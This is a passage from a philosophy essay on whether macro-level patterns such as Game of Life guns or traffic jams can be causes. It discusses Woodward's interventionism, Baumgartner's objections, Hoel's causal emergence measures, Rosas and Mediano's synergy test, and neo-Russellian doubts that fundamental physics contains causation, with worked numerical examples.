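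A less specific macro variable does worse. Suppose U is only the presence of a gun aimed at C. The 46-step gun could then be at any point in its cycle. Its gliders keep C alive for five steps of each cycle, so C would be alive at step 200 for only five of the 46 possible timings. Like raising total cholesterol, putting such a gun on the grid does not have one definite effect on C at that step. If the effect is instead that C comes alive at some time, the timing doesn't matter and the less specific variable is good enough. Whether the micro details are irrelevant thus depends on the effect as well as the cause.

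The coarse-grainings that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata meet the condition exactly. In their summary of rule 146, a block of three cells counts as off in seven of its eight possible arrangements. Which of the seven it is in affects individual cells but makes no difference to whether any block is on at any later step. Such perfect cases are rare outside models. *Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's account and allows autonomy to be partial, so that some lower-level details are irrelevant once the higher-level facts are fixed, while others still matter.

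### Whether anyone can intervene on a gun

Woodward's account faces a difficulty that comes from his own definition of an intervention. Baumgartner raised it against Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who had claimed in 2007 that interventionism defeats the exclusion argument and provides an experimental test for macro causes. His argument concerns minds and brains, but it applies to the gun in the same way:

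1. The gun supervenes on the arrangement of cells without being identical to it, and neither of them causes the other.
2. The arrangement causes C to come alive, so it does so by a route that avoids the gun.
3. An intervention on the gun with respect to C must therefore be statistically independent of the arrangement.
4. Nobody can add or remove a gun without changing the arrangement.
5. So no intervention on the gun with respect to C is possible, and by Woodward's definition the gun is not a cause of C's coming alive.

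The argument does not use Kim's exclusion premise. Leaving the arrangement out of the set of variables does not help, because the fourth condition on interventions covers every other cause of the effect, including those outside the set. Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion, and infers that either the definition is too strict or the macro property reduces to its base.

Shapiro and Sober had already said that holding the micro base fixed is the wrong test. Woodward agreed, and in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) he defended the view that supervening properties can be causes. His amended definition makes an exception for supervenience, so the experimenter does not have to hold the arrangement of cells fixed. An intervention on the gun may change that arrangement and affect C through it. The experimenter must still control for ordinary confounders, such as a second gun aimed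 at the same cell.

Scientific practice supports the exception. Researchers testing whether a drug works do not try to give it to patients while holding fixed the chemistry of what they swallow. That would be impossible, and nobody thinks this shows that taking the drug has no effect.

Weslake reaches a similar result in a different way. He requires that the variables in a causal model be independently settable, so no model can contain both the gun and the arrangement it supervenes on. He then requires an intervention on the gun to be free of confounders in every model that contains the intervention, the gun and the effect. The arrangement cannot appear in such a model, so it cannot count as a confounder, whereas a second gun can appear and does count. His version does not help dualists, who think that a mind and its physical base could in principle vary separately. The two can then appear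 in one model, where the physical base leaves the mind no causal role.

In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner replies that these amendments settle the dispute without evidence. The paper compares two causal structures. In the first, the micro base and the macro property both cause the effect. In the second, the macro property is still present, but only the micro base causes the effect. Their predictions differ only for an experiment that changes the macro property while its base stays the same, and supervenience makes that experiment impossible. Every result that supports one structure therefore supports the other equally well, yet the amended definition always selects the first.

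He sees two ways to understand this preference. It may be the claim that idle macro properties do not exist, but someone who believes in them would want an argument for that. Or it may be a convention for drawing diagrams, in which case the two structures are the same. Woodward prefers the second reading, since interventionists hold that structures differ causally only if interventions on them would have different results. Baumgartner replies that a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would be just as good, and would always leave out the macro cause.

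He also doubts that the drug example supports the exception. The researcher assumes that the drug's visible properties work through its chemistry, so she has only one causal process to consider. If a macro property did not reduce to its base and had powers of its own, there could be two processes, and if she let the base vary, she could not tell which one had produced the result.

This is a serious problem for philosophers who want evidence that minds have irreducible powers, but much less so for Bedau, who holds that a gun's causal powers reduce to those of its cells. By Baumgartner's reasoning, a reducible macro variable cannot confound its base, so we can count the gun as a cause. But that reasoning also implies that intervening on the gun can never reveal an influence on C besides that of the cells.

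### A causal role or a better variable

Woodward (2021) maintains in *Downward Causation Defended* that worries about exclusion do not arise once one understands interventions properly. That is true if a cause is a difference-maker, in which case the gun literally causes C to come alive and the micro-only thesis is false. A defender of the thesis can answer that by "cause" she meant production. Baumgartner quotes Kim's complaint that a macro cause would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains", and Woodward's account does not provide a separate causal chain for the macro cause.

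In the Game of Life, the micro facts also determine which macro variables make a difference. What would have happened with another gun, an eater or an empty grid follows from applying Conway's rule to a different starting arrangement. So the difference-making argument shows that some macro variables are better than a full micro description for saying what an effect depends on, but it does not show that macro patterns have any influence beyond the micro dynamics.

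People choose which effect to ask about, but the rule then determines whether a given macro variable makes the remaining details irrelevant, regardless of anyone's interests. "Better" therefore means more than convenient. Total cholesterol does not make the remaining details irrelevant, however useful a doctor might find it to have a single number.

If a traffic engineer bans a hundred particular cars from the road and a hundred others replace them, everyone will still be late. Bringing the density below the critical level will get them to work on time. But she can lower the density only by keeping some cars off the road, and each driver who then arrives on time does so because no car was in the way.

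## Measuring whether the macro level is causally stronger

A traffic engineer can tell without mathematics that it is better to control the density of cars than to control particular cars. In 2013, the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to quantify such judgements in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*. They score the causal relationships in a system at different levels of description. In some simple systems the macro level scores higher, even though the micro mechanisms completely specify the macro ones, a result they call causal emergence.

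If the score measures causal power, the macro level of these systems has power that the micro level lacks, which seems to refute Kim. Whether it does depends on how the score works.

### Effective information

The score, called effective information, comes from an imaginary experiment. An experimenter puts the system into one of its states, choosing each with equal probability, and lets it run for one step. Effective information (EI) is the number of bits that the next state reveals, on average, about the state she chose. Where H is entropy,

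EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the chosen state)

Suppose that a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those same three states, each with probability 1/3. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. If the experimenter chooses each state with probability 1/4, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. After she chooses 1, 2 or 3, there are log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty about what comes next, and after she chooses 4 there is none. So

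EI = 2 − (3/4 × 1.585) ≈ 0.81 bits

Let A be the macro state of being in 1, 2 or 3, and let B be the macro state of being in 4. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter chooses A and B with probability 1/2 each, the next macro state shows which one she chose, so EI is 1 bit, which is higher than at the micro level.

Most groupings do not help. Putting 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, for example, gives an EI of only 0.08 bits.

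One can split the score into three quantities:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 1 if every state leads to the same successor and 0 if all successors are equally common overall. The four-state system has a determinism of 0.41, a degeneracy of 0 and a log₂ n of 2, where n is the number of states. Grouping halves log₂ n to 1 but raises determinism to 1 and leaves degeneracy at 0, so (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n rises from about 0.8 to 1.

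### The same experiment at both levels

The scores of 0.81 and 1 come from different experiments. Choosing the four micro states equally often puts the system in A three-quarters of the time. Choosing A and B equally often puts it in state 4 half the time and in each of the other states a sixth of the time. The table gives the scores at both levels for each experiment.

| Experiment | Micro score | Macro score |
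|---|---|---|
| Micro states equally often (A 3/4, B 1/4) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Macro states equally often (1, 2 and 3 at 1/6 each, 4 at 1/2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two levels score the same in each experiment. The macro level appears to score higher only because the definition uses the micro score from the top row and the macro score from the bottom row. The whole gain comes from changing how often the experimenter chooses each state.

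The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this objection in his 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* and calls the gain a matter of normalisation. In his example, seven of eight states lead to state 1 and the eighth stays where it is. The micro score is about 0.54 bits, and grouping the first seven states into one macro state raises it to 1 bit. If the two macro states are weighted by the number of micro states they contain (7/8 and 1/8), the macro score is also about 0.54 bits.

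Aaronson's objection holds for every system. Anyone who knows the complete micro state can work out the macro state, but not the other way round, so in any one experiment the micro state predicts what happens next at least as well as the macro state does. Aaronson still accepts that higher-level causes exist. He says he scratched his nose because it itched, and he thinks this is compatible with his nose being made of particles.

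In a 2017 paper whose abstract Aaronson quotes, Hoel explained causal emergence by comparing it with channel capacity, Claude Shannon's term for the most information a noisy channel can carry if the sender chooses the best inputs. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, which a sender can reach by using only states 1 and 4, equally often. Grouping the states into A and B therefore helps the sender find good inputs, but the capacity is a property of the micro mechanism.

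*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) defends choosing states equally often at each level. When people measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, they don't weight the switch's positions by counting atoms. This is a good reason to try "up" and "down" equally often. But one can also calculate the micro score for that same experiment, which will be at least as high as the macro score.

### A dozen other measures

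Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, reply that the effect does not depend on effective information. They examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Nearly all of them combine two quantities:

- The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause.
- The necessity of a cause is 1 minus the probability of the effect given some other cause.

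Comolatti and Hoel's test system has sixteen states in two groups of eight. It always moves from a state in one group to a state in the other, with varying randomness in which state it reaches. At the macro level, where each group counts as one state, it therefore always alternates between two states. Every measure gave the macro level a higher score under some conditions. Comolatti and Hoel tried three ways of weighting the possible causes: equally, by how often the system visits them, and by considering only states close to the actual one. The effect appeared with all three.

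The four-state system behaves the same way. One of the measures, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without it, which equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1.

| Cause and effect | Sufficiency | Necessity | Eells's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, then state 2 | 1/3 | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| State 1, then A | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, then A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

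State 1 is a weak cause of state 2 because states 1 and 3 were equally likely to come next. State 1 always leads to some state in A, but it is not necessary for that, because states 2 and 3 do too. A is both sufficient and necessary for A to come next. The macro score is 1 no matter how often the experimenter chooses A and B, so reweighting does not explain this gain.

Comolatti and Hoel are therefore right that a macro cause can be more tightly connected to its effect than any of the micro causes is to its own. But the comparison changes the effect as well as the cause. Part of the gain arises because state 2 is a more specific outcome than A, and so harder to guarantee. The rest comes from removing detail in the cause that makes no difference, as Yablo's proportionality recommends.

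Comolatti and Hoel conclude that describing everything at the micro level would "leave some causation on the table". Yet every number in the table can be calculated from the micro probabilities. Someone considering states one at a time could overlook the relationship in the last row, but no event in the system depends on anything that the micro description omits.

They also concede Aaronson's point about his own case. When they weight causes by how often the system visits them, the overall effective information shows no causal emergence. They reply that causal emergence still appears in some individual transitions, and that the weighted measure is ordinary mutual information (the average number of bits of information that one variable gives about another), which is not traditionally a measure of causation. A macro transition can score higher than an unusually weak micro one even if the averages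 are equal, but this does not happen in the four-state system. With the micro weights at both levels, moving between states in A scores 0.42 bits in the micro description, the same as A leading to A in the macro one, and state 4 scores 2 bits in both.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel's 2025 paper revises the theory to remove its dependence on effective information. It keeps determinism and degeneracy, which generalise sufficiency and necessity, but no longer multiplies by log₂ n:

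score = determinism − degeneracy

The score runs from 0 to 1. It measures how close the system comes to having exactly one effect for each cause and one cause for each effect.

Under the original theory, causation occurs at the single level with the highest effective information. This reversed Kim's exclusion argument, since a macro level that scored higher would exclude the micro level. Hoel now finds that result counterintuitive. In the new version, he follows a path from the micro level through increasingly coarse groupings and credits each step with however much it raises the score.

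The path for the four-state system could run as follows:

| Grouping | Determinism | Degeneracy | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separate | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | – |
| 1 with 2 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1 with 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

The micro level accounts for 0.41 of the final score, and the two groupings add 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread, which he calls emergent complexity, by taking the entropy of each gain's share of the total gain. It is 0.87 bits here, while two equal gains would give 1 bit. In his own examples, a system with two large groups and no structure inside them scores 1.67 bits, and a similar system with some structure at an intermediate level scores 2.07 bits.

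Hoel says that the new theory finds causal emergence even when both levels use the same experiment. In his example, eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. Choosing the eight states equally often also chooses the two groups equally often, so nothing needs reweighting. Effective information is 1 bit at both levels and so shows no emergence, but the new score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups.

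This answers Aaronson's objection, but only because the new score measures something else. At both levels, knowing the present state gives 1 bit of information about the next state. That is a third of the 3-bit maximum for eight states, but the full maximum for two groups. The macro level therefore contains no extra information about what will happen. It scores higher because the micro description draws distinctions within each group that make no difference to the next step. Whether they make a difference is an objective matter, as it was for Woodward's conditional irrelevance. But the calculation does not support Hoel's further claim that macro levels "contribute additional causal power", because the transitions between the eight states already produce every change in the system.

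*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method from a single path to all possible groupings. The number of groupings grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 4,140 for eight. A grouping gets credit only for the amount by which it improves on every finer grouping that leads to it. In the four-state system, five of the 15 groupings get any credit: the ungrouped states, the three groupings that pair two of states 1, 2 and 3, and the grouping into A and B.

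Jansma and Hoel also show how to build a system in which only one macro level adds anything. They use cycles in which the system stays in its present state with probability 0.2 and moves to the next with probability 0.8. Merging a few neighbouring states of a cycle does not simplify its behaviour, but merging the whole cycle does, because the system never leaves it. One such system has 877 possible groupings of its states, and only one macro grouping raises the score.

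They suggest that human freedom requires the psychological level to contribute something of its own to how the brain and body work. A high score for that level would be good evidence that beliefs and intentions are the right variables for explaining what people do, but it would not show that an intention moves an arm in a way that the nerve cells do not.

### Reversible rules leave nothing to gain

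A deterministic rule is reversible if no two states have the same successor. Under such a rule, the macro level cannot score higher than the micro level in either version of the theory:

1. Because the rule is deterministic, there is no uncertainty about the next state once the experimenter has chosen a state.
2. Because it is also reversible, choosing all n states equally often makes all n successors equally likely, so the entropy of the next state is log₂ n.
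3. EI is therefore log₂ n − 0 = log₂ n, the highest value that a system with n states can have, as *Flickering Emergences* also notes.
4. Any grouping has fewer than n states, so its maximum is lower.
5. Determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0, so the micro level also has the highest possible score in Causal Emergence 2.0.

The macro level can be causally stronger only if the micro rule involves chance, as in the four-state system, or leads from several states to the same one, as in Aaronson's example. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) likewise says that the micro level has the stronger causes in many systems without uncertainty.

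Conway's Game of Life is deterministic but not reversible, so it can show a gain. A two-by-two square on an otherwise empty grid has sixteen possible arrangements of living and dead cells. If three or four cells are alive, the next step is a full block of four, and if two or fewer are alive, they all die. Nothing outside the square comes alive in either case.

Five of the sixteen arrangements lead to the block and eleven lead to the empty grid, so the micro level has an effective information of about 0.90 bits. If we record only whether at least three cells are alive, the score rises to 1 bit. The revised score rises even more, from 0.22 to 1. Yet whenever the block appears, Conway's rule for individual cells produces it. A higher macro score is therefore compatible with causal closure and with everything else the micro-only thesis relies on. The gain shows only that the number of living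 cells is more efficient to track than their arrangement.

The limit matters because the fundamental laws of classical mechanics are deterministic and reversible, as are those of quantum mechanics, except perhaps during measurement. If these laws govern all the micro facts, there can be no causal emergence relative to the lowest level on either version of the theory.

Comolatti and Hoel say that the "microscale" in their theory of causal emergence need not be the fundamental level. In neuroscience, it might be individual synapses. A model of synapses contains noise, and grouping synapses may reduce it, which would make the macro level causally stronger. But if the noise comes from molecules that the model leaves out, a model that included them would remove both the noise and the macro level's advantage. Causal emergence of this kind depends on how much the micro description omits, as does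 the new information in Gershenson's account.

Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes under such a rule, but he considers the case remote from real science. Most scientific models describe open systems, which outside influences disturb, and chaos can amplify even slight randomness. He adds that only a model of the entire universe could include every influence. Nothing outside such a model could intervene on it, and in his view it would contain no causation at all. If he is right, a defender of the micro-only thesis cannot use such a model to show that all causes are at the lowest level, because it would contain no micro causes either.

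### More than each part on its own

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues take another approach in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). They do not compare two complete descriptions of a system. They ask whether a macro feature says more about its own future than the parts do. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, give the simplest version of the test. Where I is mutual information, V is the macro feature and the sum covers all the parts,

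Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later)

If Ψ is positive, the feature counts as causally emergent.

The standard illustration uses parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. Suppose three bits start in a random arrangement and at each step move to a random arrangement with the same parity. From 101, for example, they move to 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability.

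The present parity provides 1 bit of information about the later parity, enough to predict it with certainty. No single bit provides any. If the first bit is 1, the total is still equally likely to be odd or even, because the other two bits could be anything. So Ψ is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Knowing two of the bits doesn't help either, because the parity still depends on the third.

However, anyone who knows all three bits can count the ones and determine the later parity with certainty. In this theory, "beyond the parts" means beyond each part taken separately, not beyond their joint state. Sas and colleagues build this into their definition by counting V as a feature of the system only if it gives no further information about the future to someone who already knows the complete micro state. This condition is a form of supervenience, and it rules out in advance any feature that could add something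 to the micro facts.

Causal emergence in this sense therefore counts only against predicting a system's future by studying its parts one at a time and adding up the results. A micro-level account does not depend on that method. The same point applies to the related scores for downward causation.

The parity system is also Hoel's system of eight states in disguise. Four arrangements of the bits have odd parity and four have even parity, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. The three measures disagree about it:

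| Measure | Causal emergence |
|---|---|
| Effective information | 0 bits |
| Causal Emergence 2.0 | 2/3 |
| Ψ for parity | 1 bit |

Hoel's measures depend only on the transitions between states of the whole system, while Ψ also depends on how those states divide into parts. If we relabel the eight states so that the first bit records which group the system is in, the transitions stay the same. The first bit then never changes, and the other two vary at random. The first bit alone now gives as much information as the group, so Ψ for the group falls to zero.

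Because of this difference, the limit for reversible rules does not apply to Ψ. Three bits that start at random values and never change follow a deterministic, reversible rule. Their current parity fully predicts their future parity, and no single bit gives any information about it, so Ψ is again 1 bit. A feature can therefore count as causally emergent even if the parts never affect one another.

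Hoel objects that mutual information depends on the data collected. In a record of a single run of the parity system, the parity would always be odd or always even. It would have no entropy, so knowing it would reveal nothing, and Ψ would be zero. The score would reflect the record, not the causes at work. This is a fair criticism of measures that use observed frequencies, though an experimenter can avoid the problem by setting the bits at random.

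Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, note that Hoel's method requires a search for the right grouping, which becomes very hard in large systems. The definition that Rosas and colleagues proposed needs no grouping, but researchers still have to propose a macro feature to apply the test to data. A positive result is enough to establish emergence in their sense, but a negative result is inconclusive.

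### Refinements from 2026

One reason negative results settle nothing is that Ψ subtracts the same information more than once. Suppose that the direction of a flock of ten birds reveals 1 bit about its later direction, and each bird reveals 0.2 bits about it. If all ten birds reveal the same 0.2 bits, Ψ subtracts them ten times:

Ψ = 1 − (10 × 0.2) = −1 bit

The flock fails the test even though its direction provides 0.8 bits of information that no single bird provides. Sas and colleagues correct this by adding the repeated information back. Their simplest correction adds back what all the parts share, here 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits, which brings the result to 0.8 bits. Further corrections account for information that only some of the parts share, but they require more computation. Sas and colleagues report that the method detected emergence both in simulated flocks of ten birds that steer towards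 the group, avoid collisions and match their neighbours' direction, and in data from real flocking.

The correction makes the test much more useful for large groups, where birds that fly together inevitably carry much of the same information. The test still compares the flock's direction with the birds taken one at a time. The positions and velocities of all the birds together still reveal at least as much as the flock's direction does.

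*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* avoids the double counting differently, by combining the two approaches. Its method sets all the parts independently and at random, as effective information does, so they share no information to begin with. The information they give then divides into what each part gives separately and what they give only together.

One of its examples is a network of six nodes, each on or off, grouped into three pairs. The next state of each node depends jointly on the other two pairs. If we record only whether at least one node in each pair is on, the grouping removes this joint dependence, and each pair copies the previous state of another pair, in a cycle. This macro description has an effective information of 3 bits.

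This is a good example of a macro description that makes a system easier to understand, and another example of reweighting. When an experimenter sets all six nodes at random, the chance that at least one node in a pair is on is 3/4, so the entropy of each pair's macro state is 0.81 bits. That gives the micro level an effective information of about 2.43 bits. The macro level reaches 3 bits only because the experimenter now sets each pair to on half the time. With the original weights, it would also score 2.43.

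Maximising effective information can also favour a macro description that misrepresents the system, because the score does not penalise a poor match with the micro dynamics. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that later work corrects this by requiring macro states to predict micro states to a chosen accuracy.

Liu and Zhang propose a general definition under which a coarse-graining shows emergence if it improves some specified property of the description, whether or not that property involves causes. They group two networks of 450 nodes into nine communities each. In one network, the communities are more tightly connected with each other than the original nodes were, and in the other they are less so. They claim only that a macro description is better in a stated respect and under a stated grouping. Under this definition, causal emergence is one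 kind of improvement among many, and a higher score for effective information doesn't give the macro level powers of its own any more than a higher score for connectedness does.

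## Whether there is causation at the micro level at all

Hoel finds no causation in a model of the whole universe, and many philosophers of physics have reached a similar conclusion for other reasons. They hold that fundamental physics relates the state of the world at one time to its state at other times, and that nothing in this relation is a cause. If they are right, micro causes cannot make macro causes redundant, because there are no causes at the lowest level.

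### Russell's argument

The doubt goes back to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1912 paper "On the Notion of Cause". He started from the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. Putting a penny in a ticket machine doesn't always produce a ticket, because an earthquake may upset the machine first. To guarantee the ticket, the cause has to include everything nearby that could interfere. But the more it includes, the less likely it is to happen again, and a law about something that happens only once is useless. Russell thought that advanced sciences avoid the problem by using equations instead of causal laws, and wrote that for bodies that attract each other by gravity, "there is merely a formula".

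Later philosophers have developed this into an argument with three steps:

1. The laws and the complete state of a system at one time fix its earlier states as well as its later ones.
2. Nothing less than a complete state over a large region is enough to fix what happens.
3. The laws do not pick out any part of that state as the cause.

A simple cellular automaton illustrates the symmetry between past and future. Each cell in a row copies its left-hand neighbour at every step, so the whole pattern moves one cell to the right. Each cell's previous state is therefore the present state of its right-hand neighbour. The rule works in either direction, and it gives no reason to say that the earlier row produced the later one.

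The region in the second step can be enormous. Nothing travels faster than light, so whether a match will be burning in one second depends on the state of everything within about 300,000 kilometres, most of the way to the Moon. In Newton's physics, which has no speed limit, it depends on the whole universe.

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* gives the example of President Kennedy's death in 1963. In terms of fundamental physics, Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle shot was no more a cause of it than a philosophy article published in 1951. Because the laws work both forward and backward in time, the shot was also no more a cause than the 1993 World Series.

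Russell wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause", but by 1927 he was writing that all science rests on "induction and causality" (Frisch 2020, *Notes to Causation in Physics*). Most of his successors take a milder position called neo-Russellianism. Linford (2025), in *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, defines it as the view that causation is not fundamental but that causal relations, which people rely on when choosing a medical treatment, for example, are real.

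### Causes that appear with coarse-graining

Suppose a scientist gives someone two brain circuits, each carrying an intention to raise an arm, and then disconnects one. When the arm goes up, everyone will say the connected circuit caused it. Linford, who adapts this example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, argues that the exact laws cannot support that judgement, because they make the movement depend equally on everything in a region that includes both circuits. In his view, people can make the causal claim only after coarse-graining.

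The word "equally" is too strong. Someone who knew the laws and the complete state could calculate what would follow from a small change in either circuit, and only a change in the connected one would make much difference to the arm. But the same laws would also let her start with a change to a later state and calculate backwards, so something besides the laws has to explain why only the forward calculation seems to reveal causes.

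Many philosophers find the explanation in how the universe began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* illustrates this with the detection of gravitational waves announced in 2016. Detectors in Washington State and Louisiana recorded matching signals, from which researchers inferred that two black holes had collided. To derive the collision from the laws alone, they would have needed the exact state of a region many light years across. Instead, they assumed that no wave had come in from distant space, perfectly coordinated to look like the result of a collision.

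The laws allow such a wave, but it would require an extraordinary coincidence in the initial conditions. Nobody finds the same coordination surprising in waves that spread out after a collision. On this view, causes come before their effects because the universe started in a state without such coincidences. Others, including the philosopher Tim Maudlin, reverse the explanation and say there are no such coincidences because earlier states produce later ones.

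### What happens to causal closure

Micro-determination does not mention causes, so it can hold without them. The row of copying cells satisfies it whether or not one cell causes anything in another. Some philosophers have thought a world without causes would be chaotic. Thomas Hobbes and Jonathan Edwards argued that if things could begin to exist without a cause, nothing would explain why they don't appear anywhere at any time. Linford replies that non-causal laws can explain this. For example, Newton's laws allow particles to arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time, but the structure of relativistic spacetime rules this out by limiting how fast anything can move, without having to cause anything.

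Causal closure is more vulnerable because it is a claim about causes. If no micro event is a cause, closure is false if something else, such as a traffic jam, causes a micro event, and vacuously true if nothing does. Either way, there is no micro cause to exclude the jam as a cause. The micro-only thesis would then imply that nothing causes anything.

Ladyman (2008), in *Structural Realism and the Relationship between the Special Sciences and Physics*, finds it ironic that Kim called causality "fundamentally a physical phenomenon" when many philosophers of physics find no causes in fundamental physics. He considers it an open question whether fundamental physics includes causation, and concludes that nobody should take very seriously an argument that assumes all causation is at the fundamental physical level.

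The doubt also weakens the evidence for closure. Its defenders often argue that scientists keep finding physical causes for physical effects, so all physical effects probably have them. According to *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, if fundamental physics contains no causes, it cannot provide examples for this argument. The philosopher Alyssa Ney sees the same conflict but concludes instead that philosophers should reject the claim that causation is not fundamental.

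Two of the three steps in the Russellian argument do not undermine closure. Closure allows a sufficient cause to be very large, like the 160,801 cells that determine whether cell C comes alive at step 200, and does not require one part of that cause to stand out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can hold that physics describes a vast causal web from which people pick out the few strands that interest them.

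That leaves the symmetry between past and future, which can mean either that the laws fix earlier states as well as later ones or that the laws stay the same when time is reversed. Maudlin objects that the second claim is not strictly true, since experiments imply that some laws of particle physics change under time reversal. But the copying cells show that the first claim can hold without the second. Reversing time changes their rule, so that each cell copies its right-hand neighbour, yet each row still fixes the one before it. Laws that involve chance are a more serious exception, because a theory cannot in general assign non-trivial probabilities in both directions of time. If quantum mechanics involves chance at the most basic level, its laws have a direction.

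### Closure without the word "cause"

A defender of exclusion can avoid the dispute by restating closure in terms of nomological sufficiency, so that for every micro event, some earlier micro state is sufficient for it given the laws. Ladyman describes a version in which the earlier state of the whole world suffices for its later state. That later state fixes every later macro property, so there seems to be no causal role left for an earlier macro property.

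Restated in this way, closure follows from micro-determination if the rule is deterministic. But the defender must also restate the exclusion premise without the word "cause". It then becomes the claim that an event has no more than one sufficient condition at a given time, unless the event is overdetermined, and that is false. The state of a square of 401 by 401 cells at step 0 suffices for C to be alive at step 200, and so does the state of a square of 403 by 403 cells around the same centre. The presence of a gun with the right aim and timing also suffices, as long as nothing gets in the way.

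To exclude the gun as a cause, the defender has to say that the cells do more than suffice for the effect, for instance that they produce it, which is again a claim about causation. Without that claim, she can still say, and Bedau would agree, that once the state of every cell is fixed, adding that there is a gun makes no difference to what follows.

Russell thought that mental states might determine physical states just as much as the reverse. If each state of a person's mind went with exactly one state of the brain, he argued, one could calculate the history of the world from mental states just as well as from physical ones. He accepted that this would fail if several brain states could go with one mental state. The argument fails in this way for guns and traffic jams, which are multiply realisable.

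### A rule that runs one way

Russell's argument has little force in the Game of Life, where a cell's next state depends only on its immediate surroundings and the rule is not reversible.

Russell considered a similar objection about ordinary causes. A man's death could have had many different causes, so it may seem that causes determine their effects but not the reverse. He replied that this asymmetry appears only because "death" is a vague and narrow description of what happened. This reply does not work for the Game of Life, because two different states of the entire grid can have exactly the same successor. In Russell's sense of "determine", the earlier state determines the later one but not the reverse.

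The earlier states of a cell and its neighbours are therefore as good candidates for causes as anything in a model could be. Anyone who defends the gun as a cause needs a different answer to the exclusion argument, such as that the gun is identical to its cells or that causes are difference-makers.

The neo-Russellian view that there are no causes in fundamental physics does little to secure a causal role for a real traffic jam. Cars are already coarse-grained objects, and neo-Russellians have no objection to saying that one car's braking causes another's. Even if they are right about particles, it is still an open question whether the jam causes anything beyond what the individual cars cause.

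### Transfers of energy and momentum

Some philosophers believe that causation as production survives in fundamental physics. Kim described it as involving "energy flow, momentum transfer, and the like". The philosopher Phil Dowe has worked out this idea using conserved quantities, whose totals stay the same in a closed system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, his account has two parts:

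- A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge.
- A causal interaction is a meeting of two such paths at which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

A cue ball that strikes another ball and gives it momentum meets both definitions. The account is harder to apply to electromagnetic fields, because their energy doesn't flow along uniquely identifiable paths. The account also doesn't determine which event is the cause and which is the effect, since the same exchange could happen in reverse. Dowe gets the direction from statistical patterns in the world, much like those who appeal to the universe's initial conditions.

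The account also gives little support to the micro-only thesis. A baseball has momentum, the sum of its particles' momenta, and can pass some of it to a window, so it counts as a cause as much as its particles do. Patterns are less likely to qualify. A traffic jam often moves backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, so it does not carry the cars' momentum with it. The Game of Life has no energy or momentum, and the number of living cells is not conserved. If causation required conserved quantities, neither gliders nor cells could cause anything.

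Conservation laws do not establish closure either, unless one already accepts an account like Dowe's. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes a world in which one non-physical substance is about to stop a billiard ball from reaching the pocket, and a second blocks the first. The ball moves as it would in our world, and no energy appears or disappears. But the ball would not have reached the pocket without the second substance, which is therefore a cause if causes are difference-makers. On Dowe's account, the second substance is not a cause, since it gave the ball nothing. The physical facts are the same in both worlds, so those facts alone cannot settle whether closure holds.

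### Two proposals from 2026

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *Causal Stance* that Kim treated determination by physical law and causal closure as the same thing, although they belong to different ways of describing the world. The physical stance uses equations such as f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration but has no direction. The causal stance uses assignments such as a := f/m, which means that changing the force changes the acceleration. Likewise, warming a room changes a thermometer's reading, but changing the reading does not warm the room. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi conclude that causal closure is undefined in the physical stance and can fail in the causal stance while physical determinism remains true.

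They describe a system of this kind in which the higher level selects an equation as a target, and a feedback mechanism adjusts the lower-level states until they satisfy it, much as a thermostat brings a room to a chosen temperature. In the causal stance, the higher level changes the lower one, so lower-level causes are not sufficient. If we replace the assignments with equations, we get a single deterministic system.

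Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that the higher level contains additional physical parts, which select the target. Closure fails only if the micro facts leave out these parts. The micro facts should include them, and are then sufficient for everything the system does. The model shows how one part of a system can control another, and psychologists may well need a language for that, but it does not show that a whole can affect its parts in a way that the parts together do not.

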